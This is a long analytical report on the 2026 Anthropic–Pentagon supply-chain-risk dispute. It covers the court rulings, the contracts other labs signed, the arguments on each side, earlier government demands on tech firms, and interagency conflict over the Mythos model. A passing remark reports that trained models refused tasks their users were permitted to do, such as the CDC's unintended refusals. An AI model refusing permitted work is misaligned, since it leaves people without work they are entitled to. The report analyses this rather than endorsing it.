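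Michael's "very close" email gives some support to each court. As Lin pointed out, an official who seriously feared sabotage was unlikely to be about to sign a contract with the company he suspected. But the email also suggests that the contract terms mattered a lot, since Michael was ready to make a deal even though Anthropic could not take back its public criticism. Lin's explanation was that the government was willing to settle quietly once it had made a public example of the company. The contract terms and a wish to punish Anthropic probably both motivated the government, and the courts disagreed about which was decisive.

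Henderson objected that, under the majority's reading of the statute, a contractor would have to agree to the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat". She thought Congress had meant to protect government systems from threats such as foreign sabotage. (The summary in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* says she argued that Anthropic did fit the definition, which contradicts her own words.) Her objection has force because every major lab trains its models to refuse some requests. If trained refusals count as manipulation, the law could reach any of these labs, and the secretary would choose which to designate. The majority's defenders can answer that the secretary must still show a national security risk and that courts can review the decision.

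On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It claimed that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, based on three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favored the executive.

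Meanwhile the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defense work. Anthropic had told Lin that the full set of measures would cut its defense-related revenue by 50 to 100 percent. The appeals court never suspended the narrower ban on Pentagon work, but that ban did not cripple Anthropic, which went public in November at a value of almost $2 trillion.

### What the other labs signed

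Hegseth's claim that other vendors had raised no such concerns was an exaggeration at best, because OpenAI negotiated limits of its own. It announced an agreement for classified work within hours of the break with Anthropic and published some of the wording. The contract allows use for all lawful purposes and bars OpenAI's system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. A few days later, after criticism, OpenAI added a term that rules out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from companies.

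The weapons term in OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon adds little to existing rules. A Pentagon directive last revised in 2023 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not ban autonomous weapons, and a defense secretary can change it. OpenAI says the contract holds the Pentagon to the rules as they stood at signing, which would make the term stronger than a plain promise to obey the law. It is uncertain whether a court would read the published wording that way.

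The surveillance term probably goes beyond the law, because agencies can legally buy a great deal of data about Americans. But the word "intentional" weakens the term, because an agency that picks up Americans' messages while gathering foreigners' messages could say it had not broken it.

OpenAI also relies on technical control. It said its models would run only in the cloud, with its own safety software and with cleared OpenAI staff involved. If that works as described, OpenAI could have more practical influence over how the Pentagon uses its models than Anthropic had with its stricter contract, since Anthropic could not see or block anything. OpenAI would also be doing what the D.C. Circuit majority called manipulation. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei, whose company had just lost the Pentagon as a customer to OpenAI, called the safety layer in OpenAI's deal "safety theater".

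Elon Musk's xAI agreed to the all-lawful-uses standard in February, according to press reports. Reports in April described a classified agreement that lets the government use Google's models for any lawful purpose. It apparently says that the models are not meant for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but also that Google has no right to veto lawful operations. The phrase "not meant for" is closer to a warning than a prohibition. Neither company has published its full contract, so outsiders cannot tell how much either contract restricts the Pentagon.

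A contract term that only repeats the law still has some use. If the Pentagon used a lab's model illegally, it would also breach its contract. The lab could then leave without having to show that it disliked the policy, but only if it found out about the breach.

### The Pentagon's argument

The two sides disagree about what Anthropic forbids. In a CNBC interview on 20 November, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael said that the company's terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. RedState's account of the D.C. Circuit case says Anthropic allowed weapons development, and the California record contains only the two limits. Michael may have meant the commercial policy, which is stricter and may apply to contractors who buy Claude in the ordinary way. If so, he described a real problem for those contractors, but Anthropic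 had already offered to drop most of its restrictions for the Pentagon.

His case for the government's position has roughly four steps:

1. Elected officials, acting under the law, decide how the armed forces fight.
2. A supplier that forbids a lawful use takes part of that decision away from them.
3. Commanders need to know in advance that their tools will work for any lawful order.
4. The military therefore cannot rely on a supplier that keeps such a power.

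Anthropic accepts that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", as Amodei wrote on 26 February. He also wrote that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

Whether a restriction amounts to a veto depends on what else the Pentagon can buy. A company's refusal to make landmines does not stop an army from laying them if another company will make them. In early 2026, however, Claude was reportedly the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified systems, according to the copy of Anthropic's complaint in *anthropic sues over supply chain risk designation*, so one company's refusal mattered much more than it would in a competitive market. But the Pentagon had agreed to the restrictions and worked under them, and an elected government can choose to bind itself by contract.

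Anthropic came closest to a real veto when it proposed a way to make exceptions. According to Michael, its leaders said at a meeting on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for permission to go beyond one of the two limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any other role in operations. But an officer with two minutes to stop a missile cannot wait for a supplier's permission, and even a supplier that always gave it would be taking part in the decision.

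How much a contract's limits undermine the certainty the military needs depends on how clear they are. Suppose the Pentagon has 100 kinds of task for Claude and the contract forbids three. If officials can tell which three, they can use another company's model for those and lose little. If ten more might be forbidden, staff need legal advice on thirteen and may avoid Claude for all of them. Both of Anthropic's limits are unclear in some cases. For example, warships have carried guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles since around 1980, and a contract that bans "lethal autonomous warfare" without defining it leaves room to argue about whether the ban covers such a gun firing at a piloted aircraft. Careful definitions would help, but the people drafting them can't foresee every future weapon, and the company would have a say in some of the cases they miss.

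Thayer (2026) makes a similar argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He accepts that a company may criticize the government and refuse to do business with it, but he thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful military uses.

A broader contract would remove only part of that uncertainty. A model's training can cause it to fail at or refuse a task that the contract permits. The CDC's users ran into refusals that nobody had intended for them, and a clause allowing all lawful uses would not have made the model answer. The Pentagon can find such problems only by testing, and it would have to test a rival model offered without restrictions just as thoroughly.

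### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic defends its two limits on different grounds, and the defense of one is stronger than the defense of the other.

Anthropic bases its limit on autonomous warfare on what it knows about its product. The company says it has never tested Claude for this use and is not confident that Claude would be reliable or safe. An engine maker can refuse to approve its engine above a certain altitude without setting air force policy, and a warning from a model's developer deserves similar respect. Amodei also presented the limit as a judgment about today's technology, which leaves room to lift it later.

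The Pentagon can reasonably reply that it tests models itself, knows its weapons better than Anthropic does, and in a war may sensibly accept a tool that sometimes fails if the alternative fails more often. The lack of tests also shows only that nobody knows how reliable Claude would be. Amodei said that he had offered to work with the Pentagon to make such systems more reliable and that it had not accepted. If both sides had wanted to settle this limit on its merits, they could have agreed on tests and on a failure rate low enough to end it.

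The limit on surveillance responds to a gap in the law. Amodei told the Pentagon that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. American law mostly controls how the government collects information. It puts fewer limits on how the government uses data it already has or can buy from a broker, partly because no agency used to have enough staff to read it all.

As a hypothetical example, suppose an agency buys one page of data a month on each of 300 million people, or 3.6 billion pages a year. An analyst who reads 200 pages a day for 250 days a year gets through 50,000 pages, so the agency would need 72,000 analysts. If a model can read a page for one cent, the same work costs $36 million a year. The law is the same in both cases, but before such models, only the lack of analysts protected people from having all this data read.

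The argument that elected officials should decide is stronger for surveillance than for weapons, because Anthropic has no special expertise in what Congress ought to forbid. A company that disagrees with the law can campaign to change it, as Anthropic does. But Anthropic was not trying to stop anyone else from selling the Pentagon a surveillance tool. In secret work, "lawful" also tends to mean whatever the government's own lawyers believe is lawful until a court rules otherwise. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' phone records went beyond what Congress had authorized, after the program had run for years with a secret court's approval. A supplier that had accepted "any lawful use" would have had no contractual grounds to object during those years.

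Because Anthropic could not check compliance, both limits protected people only as far as officials chose to honour them. The limits would still have given a uniformed lawyer or a contractor's employee a written rule to cite.

### What simply ending the contract would have settled

The Pentagon could have stopped buying from Anthropic without calling the company a threat. Lin stressed that the department is free to choose its AI vendor, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. The department had committed little of the $200 million in the agreement, so it could have stopped placing orders and moved its work to labs that had accepted its terms. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, also noted that the department chose not to wind down the relationship through ordinary procurement.

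If the Pentagon had ended Anthropic's contract in the ordinary way, it would have met the requirement in Hegseth's January memorandum that every AI contract allow any lawful use. Anthropic would have kept its limits and lost a customer. It might still have sued, since the government may not drop a contractor merely for its opinions, but the Pentagon could have argued that Anthropic had refused a contract term and that courts usually tolerate the government's choices as a customer.

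It would not have removed Claude quickly. Trump's order allowed six months, and CNBC reported that the Pentagon kept using Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. It also would not have reached the Claude models inside other companies' products. The government told Lin that ordinary procurement powers could not deal with Anthropic as a subcontractor. She answered that Michael's memo never mentioned this problem, and that existing rules already restrict subcontracting with debarred suppliers. Those rules may not cover Anthropic, because debarment is a penalty that needs a legal cause, and turning down a contract term may not be one.

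The Pentagon had a simpler remedy for subcontractors, since it could specify in its contracts which models a supplier may build into a military system. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the government's own lawyers said that, separately from the § 3252 designation, the department could tell contractors not to use Claude even for writing software.

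Quietly ending the contract, however, would have given other labs little reason to accept the Pentagon's terms, because losing one contract harms a lab far less than exclusion from all defense work. Lin believed the government wanted to make an example of Anthropic for this kind of reason. The threat of exclusion may win better terms from labs that already depend on defense customers, but it also gives other companies a reason to avoid the Pentagon. Trade associations for government contractors told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process.

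## How have technology firms answered earlier state demands?

Governments had made demands of technology companies for years before the Pentagon gave Anthropic its deadline. They had asked for customers' messages, software to unlock a phone, help analyzing drone footage, and satellite coverage over a battlefield. Some companies cooperated in secret, while others went to court or gave up the work.

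### Secret cooperation and a secret lawsuit

After the attacks of September 2001, President George W. Bush authorized the NSA to intercept some Americans' international calls and emails without the usual warrants, and AT&T helped the agency do so. The public learned of the company's role in 2006 from Mark Klein, a former AT&T technician. Klein said that the NSA had built a secret room in AT&T's San Francisco switching center, which gave the agency access to a vast amount of traffic (Wolfson, *The NSA, AT&T, and the Secrets of Room 641A*).

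No court had ordered AT&T to take part. The government had sent the phone companies letters saying the president had authorized the program. Customers sued AT&T, and in mid-2006 a judge refused to dismiss the case. Two years later Congress ended the case with a law that lets the attorney general require courts to dismiss such lawsuits, according to the digital rights group EFF, whose lawyers led the customers' case. No court decided whether AT&T had broken the law.

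Supporters of immunity argued that a company should not be held liable for trusting the president's written assurance in an emergency, and that without protection firms would hesitate to help the next time. But a company that expects immunity has less reason to ask for a warrant, and in a secret program it may be the only party outside the government able to ask for one.

USA Today reported in 2006 that at least one phone company, Qwest, had refused to give the NSA its customers' call records because it doubted that the request was legal. Its former chief executive, Joseph Nacchio, later claimed that the government had withheld contracts in retaliation. He said this while fighting insider trading charges. A jury convicted him, and no court accepted his claim about the contracts.

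The Protect America Act of 2007 allowed the US government to order companies to hand over foreigners' communications without a warrant for each person. Yahoo refused and challenged the orders before the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret, but lost on 25 April 2008. According to Techdirt's *More Yahoo vs. The NSA*, Yahoo's lawyers could not read the ruling until 29 April and received a copy only on 5 May, when the government demanded an answer the same day. The government then asked the court to fine Yahoo $250,000 a day. The fine would have doubled every week, according to ITPro's *Yahoo reveals fine threats of up to $250,000 by US government*.

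The fine would have cost Yahoo $1.75 million in the first week, but because it doubled every week, the total after twelve weeks would have been about $7.2 billion, roughly Yahoo's revenue for the whole of 2008. The court refused to suspend the order during Yahoo's appeal, so the company had to start handing over data before the appeal was decided, as Techdirt's *Yahoo Threatened With A Secret $250,000 Per Day Fine* describes. The appeal ended more than fifteen weeks after the ultimatum, when a higher court ruled against Yahoo on 22 August 2008.

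ABA Journal's *US threatened $250K daily fine* relays a Washington Post report that officials, with the court's permission, showed other firms documents from the case to persuade them to comply. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists slides that named nine companies, including Microsoft, Google, Facebook and Apple, as sources for a collection program called PRISM. The companies denied that the NSA had direct access to their servers and said they handed over only what the law required.

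The exposure embarrassed the firms in front of foreign customers, and they began to encrypt much more of their data. In 2014 Apple changed the iPhone so that the company could no longer unlock a customer's phone to hand over its contents.

### Apple in California and in Britain

In December 2015 a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI seized an iPhone that one of them had used for work, but couldn't safely guess the passcode because the phone might erase its data after ten wrong tries. On 16 February 2016 a judge, having heard only the government's side, ordered Apple to help. To comply, Apple would have had to write a version of its operating system without these protections. The government relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets courts issue orders they need to do their work.

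Apple published its refusal the same day. It had already handed over the data it held and sent engineers to advise the FBI, but it argued in *A Message to Our Customers* (2016) that the new software could unlock any iPhone in someone's possession. The government replied that it wanted to open one phone, with a warrant, in a terrorism case. Some Apple engineers told The New York Times that they would resign rather than write the software.

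On 28 March the government asked the judge to withdraw the order, saying an outside vendor had opened the phone, so no court settled the argument. The Los Angeles Times' *Race to unlock San Bernardino shooter's iPhone was delayed* (2018) reported that the phone held nothing about the plot.

The FBI needed Apple less than it believed. According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Special Inquiry Regarding the Accuracy of FBI Statements* (2018), the head of one FBI unit knew that a vendor was almost 90 percent of the way to a solution, but he began asking vendors for help only days before the government went to court. The head of the unit handling the phone was annoyed that his colleague had found a way in, because the case against Apple could no longer go forward. The inspector general found that nobody had lied to Congress or the court, but that the FBI should have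 checked with its vendors before saying only Apple could help. The FBI disputed part of this and said the vendor had finished the work on its own initiative.

Under Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the Home Secretary can issue a technical capability notice, a secret order that requires a company to keep or build the means to carry out surveillance. Apple received one in January 2025. The notice reportedly covered Apple's customers worldwide. Computer Weekly, citing a court document based on "assumed facts", reported that it extended to everything those customers stored on iCloud, Apple's online storage service.

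After the Washington Post revealed the order, Apple stopped offering British customers Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that encrypts backups so that Apple cannot read them. Observers disagree about whether this was a refusal. EFF (2025) stressed that Apple had withdrawn the feature instead of building a way around the encryption, while The Record's *Apple launches new legal challenge against UK over iCloud access* described Apple as having "effectively complied". If the order covered users worldwide, Apple met much of Britain's demand for users in Britain but none of it for users elsewhere.

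Apple also challenged the order before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, but the US government helped it more. In July 2025 the Financial Times quoted a British official who expected the Home Office would "have to back down" because of American annoyance. In August Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had dropped its demand for access to Americans' data. In October the newspaper reported a second order, issued in September and limited to British users.

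The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim after this change of circumstances, and Apple brought another in July 2026. The Home Secretary still wanted to neither confirm nor deny that an order existed, but the government lost on that question. Crane (2026) explains in *Julian Milford KC, Christopher Knight KC and Raphael Hogarth in Apple case*, a note from Apple's barristers' chambers, that the tribunal inferred that the government had authorized briefings to the press, and that anyone with a passing interest already knew about the order. Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), the judges hearing the case, noted that Apple and the government expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027.

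### Companies that stopped serving a military

Google worked voluntarily on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that uses AI to identify objects in drone footage. In 2018, about 4,000 employees signed a letter against the contract and around a dozen resigned. That June, Google announced that it would not renew the contract, and it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. The contract was reportedly worth about $9 million at first, less than 0.01 percent of Google's yearly revenue. Palantir, a data analysis firm, took over much of the work, and by 2025 its Maven contract had a ceiling of about $1.3 billion.

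Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons in February 2025. Two of its executives argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies with democratic values should work with them. Staff had less influence by then, since Google had dismissed about 50 people the year before over protests against a cloud contract with Israel. In 2026 it reportedly accepted classified work on terms that allowed "any lawful purpose".

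In September 2022, Ukrainian officials asked Elon Musk to extend coverage from Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, to the area around occupied Crimea. Ukraine wanted to attack the Russian fleet there with explosive sea drones that needed the connection. Musk declined. (Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk first said that he had switched coverage off, but Isaacson later corrected this.) Musk said he did not want SpaceX to be complicit in a major act of war, and that American sanctions prevented him from providing service there without permission. He also said he would have obeyed an order from the US president.

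Ukraine had no legal power over SpaceX and no other network as good. Its sea drones still attacked the fleet in late October, so SpaceX's refusal at most delayed them. In June 2023 the Pentagon confirmed that it was buying Starlink service for Ukraine. This gave the US government a contract to rely on, though the Pentagon did not publish the terms.

In June 2025, just after President Trump suggested cancelling Elon Musk's government contracts, Musk threatened to retire SpaceX's Dragon capsule, which carries NASA's astronauts. When a stranger on X advised both men to calm down, Musk agreed. Neither man could easily have carried out his threat. Musk had said that week that NASA would supply about $1.1 billion of the $15.5 billion in revenue SpaceX expected that year. According to press reports, officials later reviewed the company's federal contracts and concluded that the government could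 not do without most of them. They also urged other rocket companies to speed up.

Microsoft withdrew some services from a military customer after a newspaper reported how the customer was using them. In May 2025 the company acknowledged selling AI and cloud services to the Israeli military during the war in Gaza and, according to Fortune, said it had found no evidence that they had been used to harm people there. On 6 August the Guardian reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft, whose standard terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, hired a law firm to investigate and on 25 September disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services.

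In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith (2025), Microsoft's president, told employees that out of respect for customers' privacy the company had examined only its own records, such as accounts and emails, and not the data that Israel's defense ministry had stored. Those records showed how much storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands. Smith also thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information the company could not access. In its final report in June 2026, Microsoft reached the same findings and promised stricter reviews of deals with security agencies, but The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026) points out that nobody had examined the contents of the stored data.

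The unit lost a supplier but probably kept its data. GeekWire relayed the Guardian's report that the unit had moved the data out in early August and planned to put it on Amazon's cloud. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reports that Google and Amazon, unlike Microsoft, had agreed to extensive use of their technology by Israel's security forces. Microsoft kept providing cybersecurity services to Israel, and Globes expected the defense ministry to seek to renew its main contracts with Microsoft on a smaller scale.

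### Which refusals held

| Demand | Could the law compel the firm? | Public at the time? | Could the state go elsewhere? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T, calls and emails, from 2001 | Nobody used a court order | No | Only to other carriers | AT&T cooperated and got immunity |
| Yahoo, messages, 2007–08 | Yes | No | No | Yahoo lost and complied |
| Apple, one phone, 2016 | Unsettled | Yes | Yes, to a vendor | The FBI withdrew its demand |
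| Apple, British order, 2025 | Yes, subject to Apple's challenge | Yes, after a leak | No | Apple removed a feature; the case continues |
| Google, Maven, 2018 | No | Yes, after staff protested | Yes | Google left, then changed its policy |
| SpaceX, Crimea, 2022 | Not by Ukraine | No | Not quickly | SpaceX refused |
| SpaceX, Dragon, 2025 | Musk's threat was untested | Yes | No | Musk withdrew his threat |
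| Microsoft, Israeli unit, 2025 | No known order | Yes | Yes, reportedly to Amazon | Microsoft kept the services off |

A company can refuse to take part in something without stopping the state from doing it. Apple in 2016, Google and Microsoft all held to their refusals, but the FBI opened the phone without Apple's help, Maven grew without Google, and the Israeli unit that Microsoft refused reportedly found another host. Only SpaceX's refusal over Crimea left a government without what it had asked for, and that lasted a matter of weeks.

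The law explains most of the difference. Yahoo faced a statute, a court willing to enforce it and a fine that no company could survive, so its objections did not change the outcome. Google and Microsoft were free to turn down a customer without a judge's approval. Apple's position in 2016 was in between. The FBI had a court order, but it rested on an old general law, and a judge in New York rejected a similar request in another case two weeks after the San Bernardino order.

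A company can more easily keep refusing a demand when the government can go to another supplier, because the government has little reason to fight, but the refusal also matters less. The one company that faced ruinous fines was the only one holding its customers' email. Publicity helped Apple in Britain because it drew in a foreign government with more influence in London than Apple had. It hurt AT&T's customers because Congress responded by protecting the company.

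The effects of employees and revenue are harder to assess because the two usually push a firm in the same direction. Google's staff won when the contract was tiny and AI researchers were scarce. Microsoft's staff also protested, and five were dismissed, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft moves to block Israeli military from using some Azure cloud*, but the company acted only after the Guardian's report. Musk dropped his threat over Dragon when a large part of his business was at stake, though perhaps he never meant it. Eight cases are too few to show how much any of these factors contributed.

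### The cases nobody hears about

Companies' secret cooperation is harder to find than their public refusals. The public knows about AT&T's room because a technician talked, about PRISM because a contractor took documents, and about the British order because someone told a newspaper. Yahoo fought in court, but its name stayed secret until 2013 (The Intercept, 2014). Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge* describes gagging orders on anyone who receives a British notice. Two members of the US Congress told the tribunal that Britain had let Apple brief the vice president and the attorney general but had forbidden it to discuss the matter further with Congress.

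Suppose, with invented numbers, that governments make 100 secret demands, and companies comply with 90 and resist 10. If the public learns of 3 of the 90 cases of compliance and 5 of the 10 cases of resistance, companies will seem to resist most demands, even though they comply with nine in ten.

In 2013, surveillance court judge Claire Eagan wrote that no company had ever challenged an order to hand over Americans' phone records in bulk under a program that an appeals court found unauthorized two years later. Companies that receive such orders can now publish rough totals, but these don't show how often a company objected. An agency that meets firm resistance in private may also quietly drop its request, and nobody outside would know.

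### A lab that is hard to replace

A demand for something a lab already has, such as stored conversations, resembles the one Yahoo fought in court and lost, and the lab will probably have to comply if a statute covers it. A demand that the lab retrain its model to stop refusing certain tasks is closer to the one Apple faced, because engineers would have to make something new. The courts never settled whether the government can compel such work. Even if the government won, it would have trouble telling whether reluctant engineers had done the work well.

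Labs probably have less power to cut off a military than the Microsoft and SpaceX cases suggest. Both companies ran their services on their own equipment and could switch them off. Anthropic cannot switch off a Claude model on the Pentagon's systems, and it doesn't have the billing records that gave Microsoft its evidence. A lab that keeps its model on its own servers is in a stronger position.

A lab's leverage also shrinks once the state starts looking for an alternative. The FBI found a way to unlock an iPhone without Apple's help in about six weeks, because a vendor had nearly finished developing one. NASA hired both Boeing and SpaceX to carry astronauts, but eleven years later it still had no alternative to SpaceX. The Pentagon gave itself six months to replace Claude, which suggests that it expected other labs' models to be good enough.

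None of these eight cases involved a product that a government thought it needed to keep pace with a rival power. Yahoo's fines show how hard a state can press for something much less important. A state that needs a lab's next model also has more reason to be careful, because it can seize stored email from an unwilling company but cannot seize a model that the company has not yet trained.

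## Which part of the state does the lab answer to?

An American AI lab deals with many government offices at once, and they want different things. In April 2026 the Pentagon was excluding Anthropic from its systems while the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was reportedly using the company's new Mythos model. White House officials were discussing how other agencies could get it too. Economists use the term common agency when several principals share one agent. Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston set out the general theory in *Common Agency* (1986).

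### Why several principals get less from one agent

Bernheim and Whinston found that principals who don't cooperate can still get the best conduct from their agent, but only if cooperating principals could get it for no more than it would cost if they could observe everything the agent did. This condition can hold when the agent is risk-neutral. Avinash Dixit's *The Making of Economic Policy* (1996) works out what happens when the agent is risk-averse.

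A single principal does best by passing on a share 1/(1 + k) of the value of the agent's work, where k combines the agent's dislike of risk with the amount of luck in the results. Holmstrom and Milgrom use the same formula. If n principals each set their own reward, the rewards add up to only 1/(1 + nk) of that value. When k is 1, a single principal passes on 1/2, while four principals acting separately pass on a total of 1/5.

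To see why, suppose that four offices each receive a quarter of the benefit from a lab's work. Each pays the lab its own reward, s, for every unit of work, and the lab does S units, the sum of the four rewards. For each extra unit of work that an office gets by raising its reward, it gains 1/4, pays s, and has to compensate the lab for taking on more risk, which costs kS. The office therefore sets s = 1/4 − kS. Adding up the four offices gives S = 1 − 4kS, so S = 1/(1 + 4k). With k at 1, each office pays 1/20. Every office bears the full cost of the extra risk but counts only its own quarter of the benefit. The total gain, after subtracting the lab's effort and risk, falls from 0.25 with one principal to 0.16 with four.

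Dixit also considered offices that care about different tasks. Each office then has reason to reward its own task and penalise the lab for time spent on the others, so the offices partly cancel one another's incentives.

The number of principals probably matters little in an ordinary contract, because a rich lab is not very averse to risk. Suppose a lab worth $2 trillion is as cautious as a household in a standard economic model with logarithmic utility. It would pay only about $2,500 to avoid an even chance of gaining or losing $100 million. If k is 0.01, one principal passes on 0.99 of the value and four pass on 0.96. But the same lab would pay about $2.5 billion to avoid an even chance of gaining or losing $100 billion, and an order to withdraw its best models might put that much at stake. Executives who could lose their jobs may also be more cautious than their shareholders.

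In Dixit's model, offices influence the agent with rewards, which add up even when they are too small. Actual government offices also give orders, and a lab may be unable to obey two orders at once.

### Who holds which lever

| Part of the state | Main levers over a lab | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| President and White House staff | Orders to agencies, access to officials | Told agencies to drop Anthropic, then discussed Mythos with it |
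| Pentagon | Contracts, exclusion from defense work | Excluded Anthropic |
| Intelligence agencies | Secret purchases, the classified benchmark for "covered" models | The NSA reportedly used Mythos |
| Energy Department | Contracts, nuclear weapons laboratories | Its nuclear security agency stopped work that used Claude |
| Commerce Department | Export controls, model tests by its AI standards center | Forced Anthropic to suspend two models |
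| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Investigations of unfair or deceptive business practices and of competition | Opened an inquiry into the major labs |
| Justice Department | Prosecutions and civil lawsuits | Set up a task force |
| Congress | Laws, budgets, hearings | Received notice of Anthropic's exclusion |
| Federal courts | Power to cancel an order, but only after someone sues | Reached opposite results on Anthropic |
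| States | Their own laws and lawsuits | California sued OpenAI |

The offices with formal tasks are not always the most influential. Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* notes that the June executive order gives no role to the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy. Neither the order nor a national security memorandum on AI gives the vice president's office a formal task, yet in April JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned the heads of AI companies about the security of their models.

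An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the commission's inquiry covers Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs. The inquiry gives the labs another examiner, whose concerns differ from the Pentagon's because the FTC usually works to protect consumers and competition. A company can meet every term of a defense contract and still be in trouble with the FTC for misleading its customers.

### One company, welcome and excluded

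After President Trump's order of 27 February, most civilian agencies dropped Anthropic within days. Records from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California show that the Treasury, the State Department, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and others blocked Claude or cancelled work that used it, and that NASA ended at least some of its access. On 26 March the court suspended the order. The Pentagon could still exclude the company under the other designation, but the rest of the government was free to do business with it.

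On 7 April, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a program through which selected organisations could use Mythos to find flaws in software. The company had already briefed senior officials in several agencies. On 17 April, Dario Amodei met Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. Bessent had announced in March that the Treasury was ending all use of Anthropic's products. According to news reports in the court record, the NSA and NASA were starting to use Mythos by the time of the meeting.

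An administration official explained the split between the Energy Department and the Pentagon in Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). The Energy Department worries about Chinese attacks on the electric grid, so it wants the best tool for finding weaknesses and has little interest in how Anthropic limits weapons. Anthropic's two restrictions, on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, were a serious problem for the Pentagon but barely affected the Energy Department. The same contract term can be unacceptable to one part of the government and irrelevant to another.

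Demand from other agencies helps a lab resist the Pentagon. Suppose exclusion by the Pentagon would cost a lab $1 billion, while giving up its restrictions would cost it $700 million in lost staff and customers. If the Pentagon is the only buyer in government, the lab gives in. If other agencies want the lab's new model badly enough to add $400 million in profit, exclusion costs only $600 million and the lab keeps its restrictions. This holds even if the other agencies buy for their own reasons and don't intend to help the lab.

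A second official told Axios that Anthropic was using the model "to find friendly ears in the government". The official was anonymous and also accused the company of "fear tactics", so this is weak evidence of a plan. Anthropic did put substantial resources into securing critical software, at no cost to its national security customers. That would make sense for a company looking for allies, but also for one that wanted to fix dangerous flaws before hackers found them. Either way, officials began to work around the Pentagon. Axios reported on 29 April that the White House was drafting guidance that would let agencies get around the designation and adopt Mythos.

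The NSA's position was stranger because it is part of the department that was excluding Anthropic. TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA* relays a Financial Times report that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA, customising Mythos and advising on its use. The NSA would neither confirm nor deny this, and Anthropic did not comment. If the report is right, Anthropic had staff inside one part of the Pentagon while the Pentagon's lawyers were arguing that the company could not be trusted.

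The government could defend some of this as consistent, since a supplier might be too risky for systems that direct weapons but safe enough for checking a civilian agency's software. But the NSA reportedly used Mythos for offensive cyber operations, which are hard to describe as low risk. In the California case, Judge Lin noted that the government offered no evidence to explain why it would want to work with a company it considered an intolerable threat. Each office had followed its own interest, and some of their actions became evidence against the Pentagon.

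Despite Anthropic's popularity, not every office that wanted its Mythos model had access. On 21 April Axios reported that CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, did not have the model, although other agencies were using it. Washington Technology's *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (2026) quotes one person describing a "general prohibition" on agency technology chiefs who wanted to engage further with Anthropic. That person blamed the White House cyber office, but another said the office had sometimes pushed for wider access. With no guidance from the White House, the technology chiefs who were supposed to judge Mythos learned about it from Anthropic, which briefed them in early May.

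CISA had full access to Mythos Preview by June, according to Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026), but the White House office had still not told the agency how to use the model.

### Caught between orders

Divided authority also hurts labs. In the spring, the White House rejected Anthropic's plan to give Mythos to about 70 more companies. Officials thought Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. Anthropic replied that capacity was not a constraint (Axios, *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, 2026). Meanwhile, other parts of the government were asking for Mythos themselves.

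The worst conflict began on 12 June, when the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to suspend access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic responded by blocking everyone. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reported that some NSA analysts learned about a week later that they were losing Mythos. An unnamed US official said the agency's red teams, which attack its own networks to find weaknesses, had been authorised to use the model only through Project Glasswing. The NSA may have kept earlier versions under other arrangements.

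Commerce let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to about 100 American organisations late in the month and lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with the company "to ensure alignment across the US Government" (CNA, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). But that work came after the order, when an intelligence agency had already lost access.

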